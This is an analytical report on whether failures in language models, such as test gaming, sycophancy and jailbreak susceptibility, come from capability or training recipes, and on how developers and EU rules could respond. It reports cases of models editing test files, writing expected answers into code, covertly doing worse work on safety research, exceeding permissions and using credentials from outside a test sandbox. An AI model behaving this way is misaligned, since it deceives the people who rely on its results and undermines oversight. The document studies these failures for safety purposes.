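That estimate of the variation is shaky, because the analysis had only five groups, one of them a mixed group called "Other". The estimated correlation between families' starting levels and slopes was also exactly −1, which usually means there are too few groups to estimate the two separately. Some configurations were versions of the same model, and the sizes of proprietary models came from outside estimates. Size and lengthy reasoning both had an influence. Models that reasoned at length were about 30% closer to human preferences at 1 billion parameters and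 9% closer at 100 billion.

As models from different families approach the same human average, their preferences are likely to become more alike, but their remaining errors may not. For example, one large model might give too much weight to age and another too little. Comparing these errors between pairs of models across sizes could test this.

### What breaks a sweep

A sweep is most informative when the developer trained each size separately. As Aamir and Bin Adil point out, Meta made the two small Llama 3.2 models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and then training them to imitate the 8B and 70B models. The three Llama models in their study, the 8B and the two small ones, are therefore not independent tests of size. Google also trained its Gemma 3 models by distillation, and Alibaba used larger Qwen3 models to post-train the smaller ones.

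If small models copy a failure from a large one through distillation, the failure varies less with size, which can make size seem not to matter. Distillation can also create differences between sizes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that one sign of sycophancy was stronger in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion (6.3 versus 3.3 percentage points). Both were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the paper suggests that the difference reflects how closely each could copy it.

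Models with the same name may also have been trained differently. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) finds that resistance to sycophancy rises with size in five Qwen models, but they come from three generations, and the two largest belong to the oldest. The two models with 4 billion parameters, from different generations, scored 13.1 and 6.4. That difference of 6.7 is slightly larger than the difference of 6.2 between the higher-scoring one and the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 19.3.

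Size is also a poor measure of capability. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, had models judge 300 claims using the same evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 correctly, while a model from the same family with 27 billion judged 156 correctly. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Researchers can plot failures against test scores instead of size, but test scores partly reflect how the models were trained.

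Sweeps with few sizes can mislead. Llama's rate of dropping correct answers rose from 34.6% at 1 billion parameters to 44.2% at 3 billion, then fell to 31.9% at 8 billion. A sweep that stopped at 3 billion would have suggested that larger models do even worse. Most of the sweeps described here stop between 14 and 72 billion parameters. The strongest models are proprietary, and their developers usually release only a few sizes and don't publish the parameter counts.

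The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, avoid several of these problems. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text in the same order. But they are base models, so comparing them can't show how size affects failures that come from RLHF or reasoning RL. For example, a sweep of Pythia models would probably have missed most of the effect of size on sycophancy, because that effect appears mainly after post-training.

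None of these sweeps measured test gaming. The closest evidence comes from Khalifa and colleagues' work on two Qwen models, where only the smaller one learned to cheat without a teacher. A fuller sweep would need to start with models large enough to find a flaw in a test, and count how often models find flaws separately from how often they exploit them. Researchers would also need to give every size the same post-training, once with loose tests and once with strict ones.

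## What do matched comparisons show?

A size sweep changes a model's size but keeps its training recipe roughly the same. To separate capability from training, researchers also have to change the recipe while keeping capability the same. The ideal experiment does both. Suppose a developer writes two recipes that differ only in their coding tests, which are loose in recipe P and strict in recipe Q. The developer uses each recipe to train a weak model and a capable one, matching the two weak models in ability and the two capable ones as well. These invented results show how often each model games tests.

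| | Recipe P (loose tests) | Recipe Q (strict tests) | Effect of the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Capable model | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Effect of capability | 10 points | 2 points | |

Each column shows the effect of capability under one recipe, and each row shows the effect of the recipe at one level of capability. The effect of capability is 8 points larger with P than with Q, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Here, it means most of the gaming happens only when the model is capable and the tests are loose.

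The same design can show why models fail on the same tasks if the developer trains at least two models separately in each of the four groups. A capable P model and a capable Q model share capability but not a recipe. If they fail on the same tasks nearly as often as two capable P models do, the recipe adds little. A weak P model and a capable P model share only the recipe, so comparing them shows how much shared capability adds, after allowing for their different failure rates.

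A matched comparison has to keep everything the same except the factor being studied, which is hard. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures using models that share their training text, its order, the random seed, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the number of layers. It also tests the models before any post-training, which could add other differences. A study of test gaming would have to include post-training and match it across models, because it may be the cause of the gaming.

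Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a two-by-two experiment that varied base model and fine-tuning data, rather than capability and training recipe. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on two sets of instructions, using three random seeds for each combination, and scored the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by base scored 0.104 and by fine-tuning data 0.028.

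Both scores are low, although chance would rarely produce one as high as 0.104. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture, data and ability, so the "same base" comparison doesn't separate capability from recipe. Each base model also came from a single training run, which may have had quirks that repeating the recipe wouldn't reproduce.

### How alike are two runs of one recipe?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such quirks matter. A jailbreak is a request worded to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The researchers started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They made two models from each base model, 150 in all, using the same safety post-training but with the examples in a different order. Each model then responded to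 3,212 harmful requests 20 times each, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each one.

For every pair of models, they correlated these rates across the requests. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. A standard formula corrects for this:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of one model × reliability of the other)

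A model's reliability is the correlation between the rates from two halves of its answers, adjusted to the full 20 answers. If two models' rates correlate at 0.76 and each model has a reliability of 0.95, the correlation corrected for reliability is 0.80.

| What the two models share, besides size and post-training | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
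| Neither | 0.779 |

Pretraining again on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. On the main dataset, a similar gap between models from the same run and models from different runs appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters.

Even pretraining with the same seed didn't reproduce the same failures. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the failures of models built on different runs correlated at only 0.844. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences this causes can grow over a long training run.

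These figures give a rough idea of how alike two developers' models could be if the developers trained them in exactly the same way. For models like these, the correlation would be about 0.8. A correlation near 0.98 would suggest that the two models had started from the same weights.

The models with different data still correlated highly, at 0.779. But they all had the same size and the same post-training, so the experiment can't show which of these made them alike. Some requests were also easier to refuse than others, whatever the model. When Chang and colleagues removed these differences in difficulty from a subset of the requests, the gap between same-run and different-run models grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the similarity between separate runs therefore probably came from the same requests being hard for all of them. The gap also remained when the researchers used other safety data,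 but they gave all the models in that comparison the same new data. To find out how much common post-training contributes, they would have to correlate models with different safety training.

The data mattered much more for how often models failed. It accounted for 49% of the variation in their average failure rates, with a wide 95% interval of 12% to 70%. Differences between pretraining runs on the same data accounted for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. Models from two developers with similar data might therefore fail about equally often but on different requests.

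A two-by-two experiment with only one model in each group could easily mislead. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, 23% of comparisons ranked the datasets in the opposite order to the averages of all their models. Another weakness is that the automatic judge missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, which fell to 28% after a check against human labels. However, the gap between same-run and different-run models also appeared when people labelled the answers of four models.

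### The same text, used by different developers

EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, an open collection of text. The chip company Cerebras trained its Cerebras-GPT models on the same text, but with a different tokenizer and training recipe. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested whether the shared text made the two developers' models alike.

Researchers gave each model 250 short prompts, mostly unfinished statements of fact, and listed its 20 most likely next tokens for each. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of tokens on both by the number on at least one, so two lists that shared 10 tokens would score 10/30, or 0.33. Some tokens are likely after almost any prompt, so they subtracted the score for lists from different prompts.

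Cerebras-GPT and Pythia scored 0.35 with each other, compared with 0.15 for pairs of models with no known relationship. Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.43 with one another, as did Pythia and RWKV, which was trained on the same text but isn't a transformer.

Capability probably doesn't explain all of this similarity. Wu, Zhao and Chen followed two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, through their training. After 0.7% of training, the right answer was among a model's 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of the factual questions they checked, but the two models' similarity had already reached 0.25. It peaked at 0.43 after 5.6% of training and had fallen to 0.34 by the end. However, the two models share a developer, a tokenizer and a training recipe, and any of these could have contributed to their similarity. The researchers didn't follow Cerebras-GPT through training.

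These results are about the models' outputs rather than their failures, and two models can assign high probability to the same words yet get different questions wrong. The models compared are also base models, and post-training might hide the similarity or add to it.

### One base model, different post-training

The Allen Institute has released versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 from after each stage of post-training, so researchers can test at which stage a failure appears. Both models go through fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally reasoning RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.

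*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) attributes most of Olmo 3's sycophancy to DPO, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) concludes that sycophancy is mostly in place by the end of fine-tuning. The table gives both papers' rates.

| Model and test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
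|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, pushback on multiple-choice answers (Blank) | 12% | 32% | little change |
| Olmo 3 7B, pushback on maths and medical answers (Yang) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, agreeing with users' opinions (Yang) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, pushback on maths and medical answers (Yang) | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, agreeing with users' opinions (Yang) | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

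Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues used questions that every model in their study had answered correctly, and their simulated users objected without suggesting another answer. In Yang and colleagues' test, users started with a simple objection and moved on to arguments and citations. Olmo 3 already gave in to this heavier pressure most of the time after fine-tuning, so DPO had less room to make it worse. Both groups found that Tülu 3 gave in to pushback slightly less often after DPO. A training stage can therefore have different effects on two models, or on two kinds of sycophancy in the same model.

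Blank and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time. For about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On their test, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small model. Training only on such pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they kept the pairs but marked the small model's answers as preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

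These two students had the same base, fine-tuning, prompts and answers. Both could answer the test questions, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference between them. Training a model to prefer a much weaker model's answers may have lowered its general ability, but that can't easily explain why it stopped giving in on questions it had answered correctly.

The sycophancy didn't come from visible examples either. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the preference data in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs made no difference. Subliminal learning from lists of numbers is weak between model families, but here the sycophancy passed from Qwen teachers to an Olmo student through ordinary, apparently harmless answers. It also passed to Tülu 3 when the researchers replaced the answers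 in its preference data with answers from the same two teachers. Developers who build preference data with the same teachers could therefore produce the same failure without copying each other's models.

Models with the same base can also be equally sycophantic but give in on different questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 versions of 30 models, saved over the course of their training. They showed each version a short moral story and a verdict they had written but presented as the model's own, then had a user disagree. Models sometimes abandoned the verdict even when the user applied no pressure, so the researchers subtracted that effect.

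Most of the models already showed sycophancy before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it rose sharply late in base-model training, when the developers added text containing instructions. But the base model's behaviour was a poor guide to which stories would later make the finished model give in. For Tülu 3 8B, using the behaviour of the version saved after DPO to predict this removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%. The comparison is uneven, since the DPO version is just one stage away from the finished model. Still, it suggests that a common base doesn't give models the same weak points when their post-training differs.

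This fits Chang and colleagues' results, although they found that the pretraining run mattered most. They changed only the order of the post-training examples, while Huang and Cai compared models with different post-training data and methods. B and C probably share neither a pretraining run nor the details of their post-training. If their models fail on the same tasks more often than difficulty can explain, generally similar recipes may not be enough to account for it. The models might share a teacher, a dataset or a base model.

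### Other failures that change with post-training

Reinforcement learning alone can make the same base model more or less likely to give harmful help. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave such help when asked. On one benchmark, the base model did so for 39.0% of requests. The Allen Institute had also trained five models directly from that base with reinforcement learning on different tasks. Their rates were 10.3% after training on following instructions, 20.2% on a mixture of tasks, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general requests. Size and pretraining don't explain this range because all five models share them, but the models may differ in ability because of their different training tasks.

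Latif and colleagues also compared Olmo 3's two main branches, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning branch finished with a higher rate of harmful help (7.6%) than the direct branch (3.9%). But the direct branch had an extra round of fine-tuning, so the difference may not come from reasoning.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a closer match, because users can turn lengthy reasoning on and off without changing the weights.

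| Parameters | Harmful help, reasoning off | Harmful help, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning at length generally makes a model more capable, and here the models gave harmful help more often when they reasoned at length. This was true at every size, although the difference at 8 billion parameters could be chance. The larger models are also more capable, but they mostly gave harmful help less often than the small ones. Two ways of increasing capability were therefore associated with opposite changes in the same failure. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate capability, because Alibaba trained the models to answer in both modes and could have made one mode safer.

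Post-training can change how a model fails as well as how often. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that override tasks that conflict with their beliefs. On safety topics, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 did this without telling the user in 6.2% of cases after fine-tuning and 46.9% after DPO. Failures in other developers' models tended to be more visible to the user. Claude Sonnet refused in 46.6% of cases and silently overrode the task in 1.3%, while Google's Gemma 3 27B added a visible disclaimer in 24.4%.

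*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also reports that confident factual errors in Tülu 3 8B jumped at the DPO stage, from 258 to 621, or from 1.16% to 2.79% of answers. But the same stage made the model slightly less likely to give in to pushback.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Matching models by capability requires a fair measure of it, but a benchmark score depends partly on how much a model has practiced that type of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls such practice "training on the test task". It differs from leaking the test because the model never sees the actual questions.

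One study compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

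They checked this explanation by creating the gap themselves. They gave practice questions to only one of two copies of each of the larger older models, which produced differences between the copies of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they then gave both copies the same further practice, the differences almost disappeared.

Practice also changed how much pretraining the older models needed before an ability seemed to appear. Without practice, they did no better than guessing on MMLU until pretraining reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they rose above guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth as many. A threshold that seems to reflect capability can therefore depend on how the models were trained. If only large models game tests, small ones might be unable to, or they might have had too little practice at that kind of task.

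*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also compares models' rankings after equal preparation, but it replaces the practice questions with a short round of reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training data. Two mathematics benchmarks ranked the same models quite differently before this step, and their rankings agreed much more closely afterwards.

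Equal preparation is useful for comparing abilities, such as how well A's and B's models can find a flaw in a test, but less useful for comparing what models tend to do. For example, fine-tuning both models on honest solutions might remove the habit the researchers wanted to measure.

### Successive models from one developer

Successive models from one developer can fail at very different rates, even though they probably share much of their training and so might look well matched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. In November 2026, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research, a problem that its predecessor barely showed and that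 grew during reinforcement learning. Help Net Security reported that month that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

These cases are strong evidence that not every failure grows with capability. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of capability alone, because developers usually change the data, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the safety training between releases, and they work hardest on failures they already know about. OpenAI designed its test after a real incident, so it had a reason to train the next model not to repeat that behaviour. The failure rate could therefore fall because of targeted training, or because the newer model is better at recognising a test.

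### What limits the match

The most closely matched comparisons use small models. Chang and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters because each comparison needs several complete pretraining runs. They cite a project with 7-billion-parameter models in which each run took about 15,000 hours of high-end chip time. Blank and colleagues trained only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If test gaming needs skills that models this small lack, these experiments could miss the effect of capability entirely.

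With larger models, researchers usually have to choose existing ones with similar scores, and noise in the scores makes the match worse than it looks. Suppose models trained with recipe P average 60 on a benchmark, models trained with recipe Q average 70, and a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is noise. A researcher picks one model from each group that scored 65. The P model was probably lucky, and its true ability is likely to be about 64. The Q model was probably unlucky, and its true ability is likely to be about 66. In general:

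remaining difference in ability = share of noise × difference between the groups' averages

In this case, the difference is 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. If more capable models game tests more often, the Q model will game them slightly more often, and the researcher will wrongly blame its recipe. Averaging several benchmarks reduces the noise.

The cause of a failure is harder to trace when a developer keeps its training methods secret. Blank and colleagues could trace a failure to one choice of teachers because the Allen Institute publishes its data and the model from each stage. For a proprietary model, only the developer could repeat part of the post-training with one element changed.

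## What should a safety case do with a failure seen elsewhere?

Nobody is likely to run a matched comparison on the leading models soon, so developer A has to decide what to do about its coding model without one. It can start by writing down rough probabilities, which others can check and dispute.

Suppose that only B's model has gamed tests so far. A sees a 30% chance that capability caused the failure, a 40% chance that a training step did, and a 30% chance that it was an accident peculiar to B. Capability would affect every model in B's tier, while a training step would affect every model that went through it. A assumes that an affected model has a 60% chance of showing the failure and any other model a 2% chance. These numbers are illustrative, since matched comparisons don't yet show which cause dominates among the most capable models.

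### What C's failure adds

Testers then find the same failure in C's model, which is in the same tier as B's. To update, A multiplies the probability of each cause by the chance that C's model would fail this way if that cause were the real one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Cause of B's failure | Before C's failure | After, if C used the step | After, if C didn't use the step |
|---|---|---|---|
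| Capability | 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.426 = 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.194 = 0.93 |
| Training step | 0.40 | 0.24 / 0.426 = 0.56 | 0.008 / 0.194 = 0.04 |
| Accident at B | 0.30 | 0.006 / 0.426 = 0.01 | 0.006 / 0.194 = 0.03 |

If C used the step, its failure makes an accident very unlikely. But that failure was equally likely whether capability or the step was the cause, so the odds between them are still 3 to 4. Ten more failures at developers that used the step would not change those odds. If C didn't use the step, its failure alone raises the probability that capability is the cause to 0.93.

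A clean result can be informative too. If C didn't use the step and its model passes the tests honestly, the probability of capability falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Testers are less likely to publish clean results, so A may have to ask for them.

The calculation depends on C's failure being separate evidence. If C trained its model on the outputs of B's, the model could have inherited even an accidental fault. If the chance of that were 60%, C's failure would be equally likely under all three causes, and A's probabilities wouldn't change.

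The strength of this evidence also depends on how broad the label is. B's model writes the expected answers into its programs, while C's edits the test file. If "gaming the tests" is so broad that 20% of unaffected models would fit it, C's failure without the step raises the probability of the capability explanation to only 0.56.

It is also possible that gaming requires both capability and the step. For models in B's tier, this explanation makes the same predictions as the step alone, so A can count it as part of the 0.4. The two explanations make different predictions only for weaker models, such as D's.

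### How likely is A's model to fail?

A can now work out the chance that a given model has the failure. For a model in B's tier that went through the step, the formula is:

chance of failure = 0.6 × (capability + step) + 0.02 × accident

If a model is in the same capability tier but skipped the training step, the probability that the step caused the failure moves to the second bracket. If a model is weaker but used the step, the probability that capability caused the failure moves there instead.

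| Model | Only B's has failed | C's fails too, with the step | C's fails too, without the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier, used the step | 43% | 59% | 58% |
| Same tier, didn't use the step | 19% | 27% | 56% |
| Weaker, used the step | 25% | 35% | 4% |

If A used the step, its model has a nearly 60% chance of failing, regardless of how C trained its model. A should retest and doesn't need to settle the cause first.

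The cause matters much more to D and E. E's model is as capable as B's but never went through the step, while D's model is weak. If C's model failed without the step, the risk for E's model rises from 27% to 56% and the risk for D's falls from 35% to 4%. Suppose an undetected failure would cost D 20 times as much as a retest that was sure to catch it. Retesting is then worthwhile when the risk is above 5%, so D should retest at 35% but not at 4%.

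The cause also affects which remedy A should choose. Suppose A used the step, retests its model and finds the failure. It could tighten its coding tests and train a new model of the same ability. With these numbers, the new model would still have a 27% chance of failing if C had used the step, and a 57% chance if C hadn't. In the second case, A should rely more on protections outside the model.

If the retest finds nothing, the remaining risk still depends on the earlier probability. Suppose the retest detects four out of five failing models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would then lower a risk of 59% to 22%, and a risk of 27% to 7%. A developer that shares both the tier and the step therefore needs a more thorough test before it can reassure its customers.

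### Which models count as comparable under EU rules?

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), includes a test of whether one model is as safe as another. A developer starts with a "safe reference model", which must have been through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

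The developer must have enough information about the reference model's "relevant architectural details, capabilities, propensities, affordances, and safety mitigations". The code assumes that a developer has this information about its own models, but about another developer's model only if it has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights. Developer A could hardly use Developer B's proprietary model as a reference, so it would probably choose one of its own.

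A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

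Developers must allow a wide safety margin for missing information and measurement error. A web copy of the chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has slightly different wording. It leaves architecture and affordances out of the list of differences, and specifies that benchmarks must cover both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk.

A model that passes can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation. But the benchmark condition makes sense mainly if risk comes from capability. Suppose A releases a smaller model and uses its current model as the reference. The smaller model will probably score lower on every benchmark, but if A used loose tests to train it and not the reference model, those scores wouldn't reveal the added risk. A would have to notice the difference in training and recognise that it mattered. The code's list of characteristics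 doesn't mention training data or rewards, although the words "such as" imply that the list isn't exhaustive.

The code sets a lower standard for learning from another model's failures. A "similar model" only has to be "assumed" to match, and Samwald and colleagues let the developer rely on any public or private information it has. This makes sense because wrongly treating B's model as similar leads A to do an unnecessary review, whereas wrongly treating a model as safe could harm users.

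If A's current model stops qualifying as a safe reference, A has six months to find another reference for any models that relied on it or to complete the assessments those models skipped.

However, the code covers only systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. Test gaming might count as evidence about loss of control, but A's promise that customers can use its code after ordinary review is mostly out of scope.

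### What makes a developer look again?

The code gives a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as one example of a reason to update a risk report. B's failure may not qualify, because a near miss is a situation that could have led to a serious incident, and a model faking a solution in front of outside testers may not be one.

Another of the code's examples fits better. It covers developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted", meaning that test results may no longer reliably predict behaviour outside the test. B's and C's failures cast this kind of doubt on A's pass rate, even if their models aren't similar to A's.

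These grounds matter because A's model hasn't changed. Signatories normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they needn't if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged. A developer could therefore leave an old report in place unless something outside the company prompts it to look again. The code gives developers "a reasonable amount of time" to make such an update, with no fixed deadline.

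Developers' safety frameworks rely heavily on capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, notes that every policy METR studied for the original August 2024 report used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise organises its work around "three areas of frontier capability". B's failure wouldn't trigger such a rule for A, because it doesn't make A's model more capable.

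OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also defines its risk tiers mainly by what a model can do. In the second of three tiers for loss of control, for example, a model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. OpenAI says its risk assessments draw on "insights from other deployed models", which may or may not include other developers' models. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might no longer hold, and a failure in a rival's model could be one of them.

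Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) uses "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that are capable enough to carry out sabotage. Above this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument against sabotage, which might include evidence that a model has no propensity to deceive users. Anthropic therefore distinguishes inclination from ability in its recommendation, but bases the threshold on ability and use.

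Both companies signed the EU code, so its triggers apply to them whatever their own frameworks say. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can request information, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

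### What A can do now

A should first take the tests that B's and C's models failed and run them on the version of its own model that customers use, with the same tools. It should also write new variants, because its model may recognise published tests. If the model never cheats on 300 independent tasks, A can be 95% confident that it would cheat on fewer than about 1% of similar tasks. That is weak reassurance if customers run a million tasks a week, because a 1% rate would mean 10,000 fakes a week.

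A also has evidence that outside testers lack. Where its privacy terms allow, it can search eight months of customers' work for edited test files and programs that only recognise the test inputs. It can also test versions of its model saved before and after reasoning RL. If the failure appears only in the later version, reasoning RL produced it. To find out whether the loose tests or the added capability caused the failure, A could repeat that stage with strict tests until the new model reached the same coding ability.

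While this work is under way, A could assume that its model games tests until it has good evidence otherwise. A would then need to tell customers in its safety case to run tests the model hasn't seen, instead of relying on ordinary review. OpenAI says it has taken a similarly cautious approach to capability thresholds, treating models as having crossed one when it couldn't rule that out.

A should also record which parts of its recipe it shares with B and C, and how it knows. Here is an invented example.

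| Part of the recipe | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for passing coding tests | yes | yes, in a published report | unknown |
| Model could edit the tests in training | no | unknown | unknown |
| Training on other developers' outputs | possibly, in a purchased dataset | no, according to B | unknown |
| Cheating filtered out of training examples | partly | unknown | unknown |

The safety case can then state in advance what evidence would require reviewing it. For example, if A argues that its model is safe because it never went through the suspect step, A should add that a failure in an equally capable model trained without the step would undermine this argument. The EU code already requires signatories to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. A condition about training would be more useful than a general promise to monitor other models.

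### Are training recipes too secret to share?

Most of the blanks in A's record are in C's column, and a yes-or-no answer from C about one of them could nearly double A's estimate of its own risk. Suppose A thinks there was an 80% chance that C used the step. After C's failure, A puts the probability that capability was the cause at 47%. That would fall to 42% if A learned that C used the step, and rise to 93% if A learned that C didn't. If A itself didn't use the step, its estimate of the chance that its own model fails would fall from 30% to 27% if C used the step, and rise to 56% if C didn't.

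C has good reasons to refuse. Its coding tasks and rewards may be part of why its model is better than its competitors', including A's. Details of a faulty checker could also help people exploit the finished model. If C trained on another developer's outputs in violation of that developer's terms, a truthful answer might expose C to legal action.

One reply is that A needs only answers to a few narrow questions, not the training recipe. C could say, without sharing any training tasks, whether it rewarded its model for passing coding tests, whether the model could edit those tests, and whether any training data came from B's model. Some developers, such as Alibaba and the Allen Institute, already disclose much more.

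But small details of a recipe can matter a lot, as the experiments on cheating showed. Two developers could both truthfully answer that they rewarded passing tests, even if only one used tests that a fake solution could pass. More precise questions would make the match more reliable but would also come closer to what C wants to protect.

A regulator could compare the developers' training recipes without showing A the others'. Under the EU code, signatories must give the AI Office a high-level description of each model's training method and data. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish, and EU law protects the confidentiality of what they send to the AI Office. If the descriptions from A, B and C shared a suspect step, the AI Office could ask A to look again without telling it what B and C had done.

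A high-level description might not mention how strict the coding tests were, and the AI Office would then have to ask for more detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) says Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading developers.

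Public disclosure would help outside researchers as well as regulators, but existing rules require only part of what they need. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That summary might show that B and C used the same dataset, but it doesn't have to show how they rewarded their models. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make visible developers' safety decisions, such as when they stop testing, without telling them what to decide. A similar list for training could record whether each developer rewarded its model for passing tests, let the model edit those tests, or checked for cheating.

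Anthropic voluntarily publishes Risk Reports on its models, but its policy lets it redact details of its training methods. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review of these reports, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. If C answered A's questions in a report of this kind, A would have to allow for the chance that the answers were wrong or incomplete.
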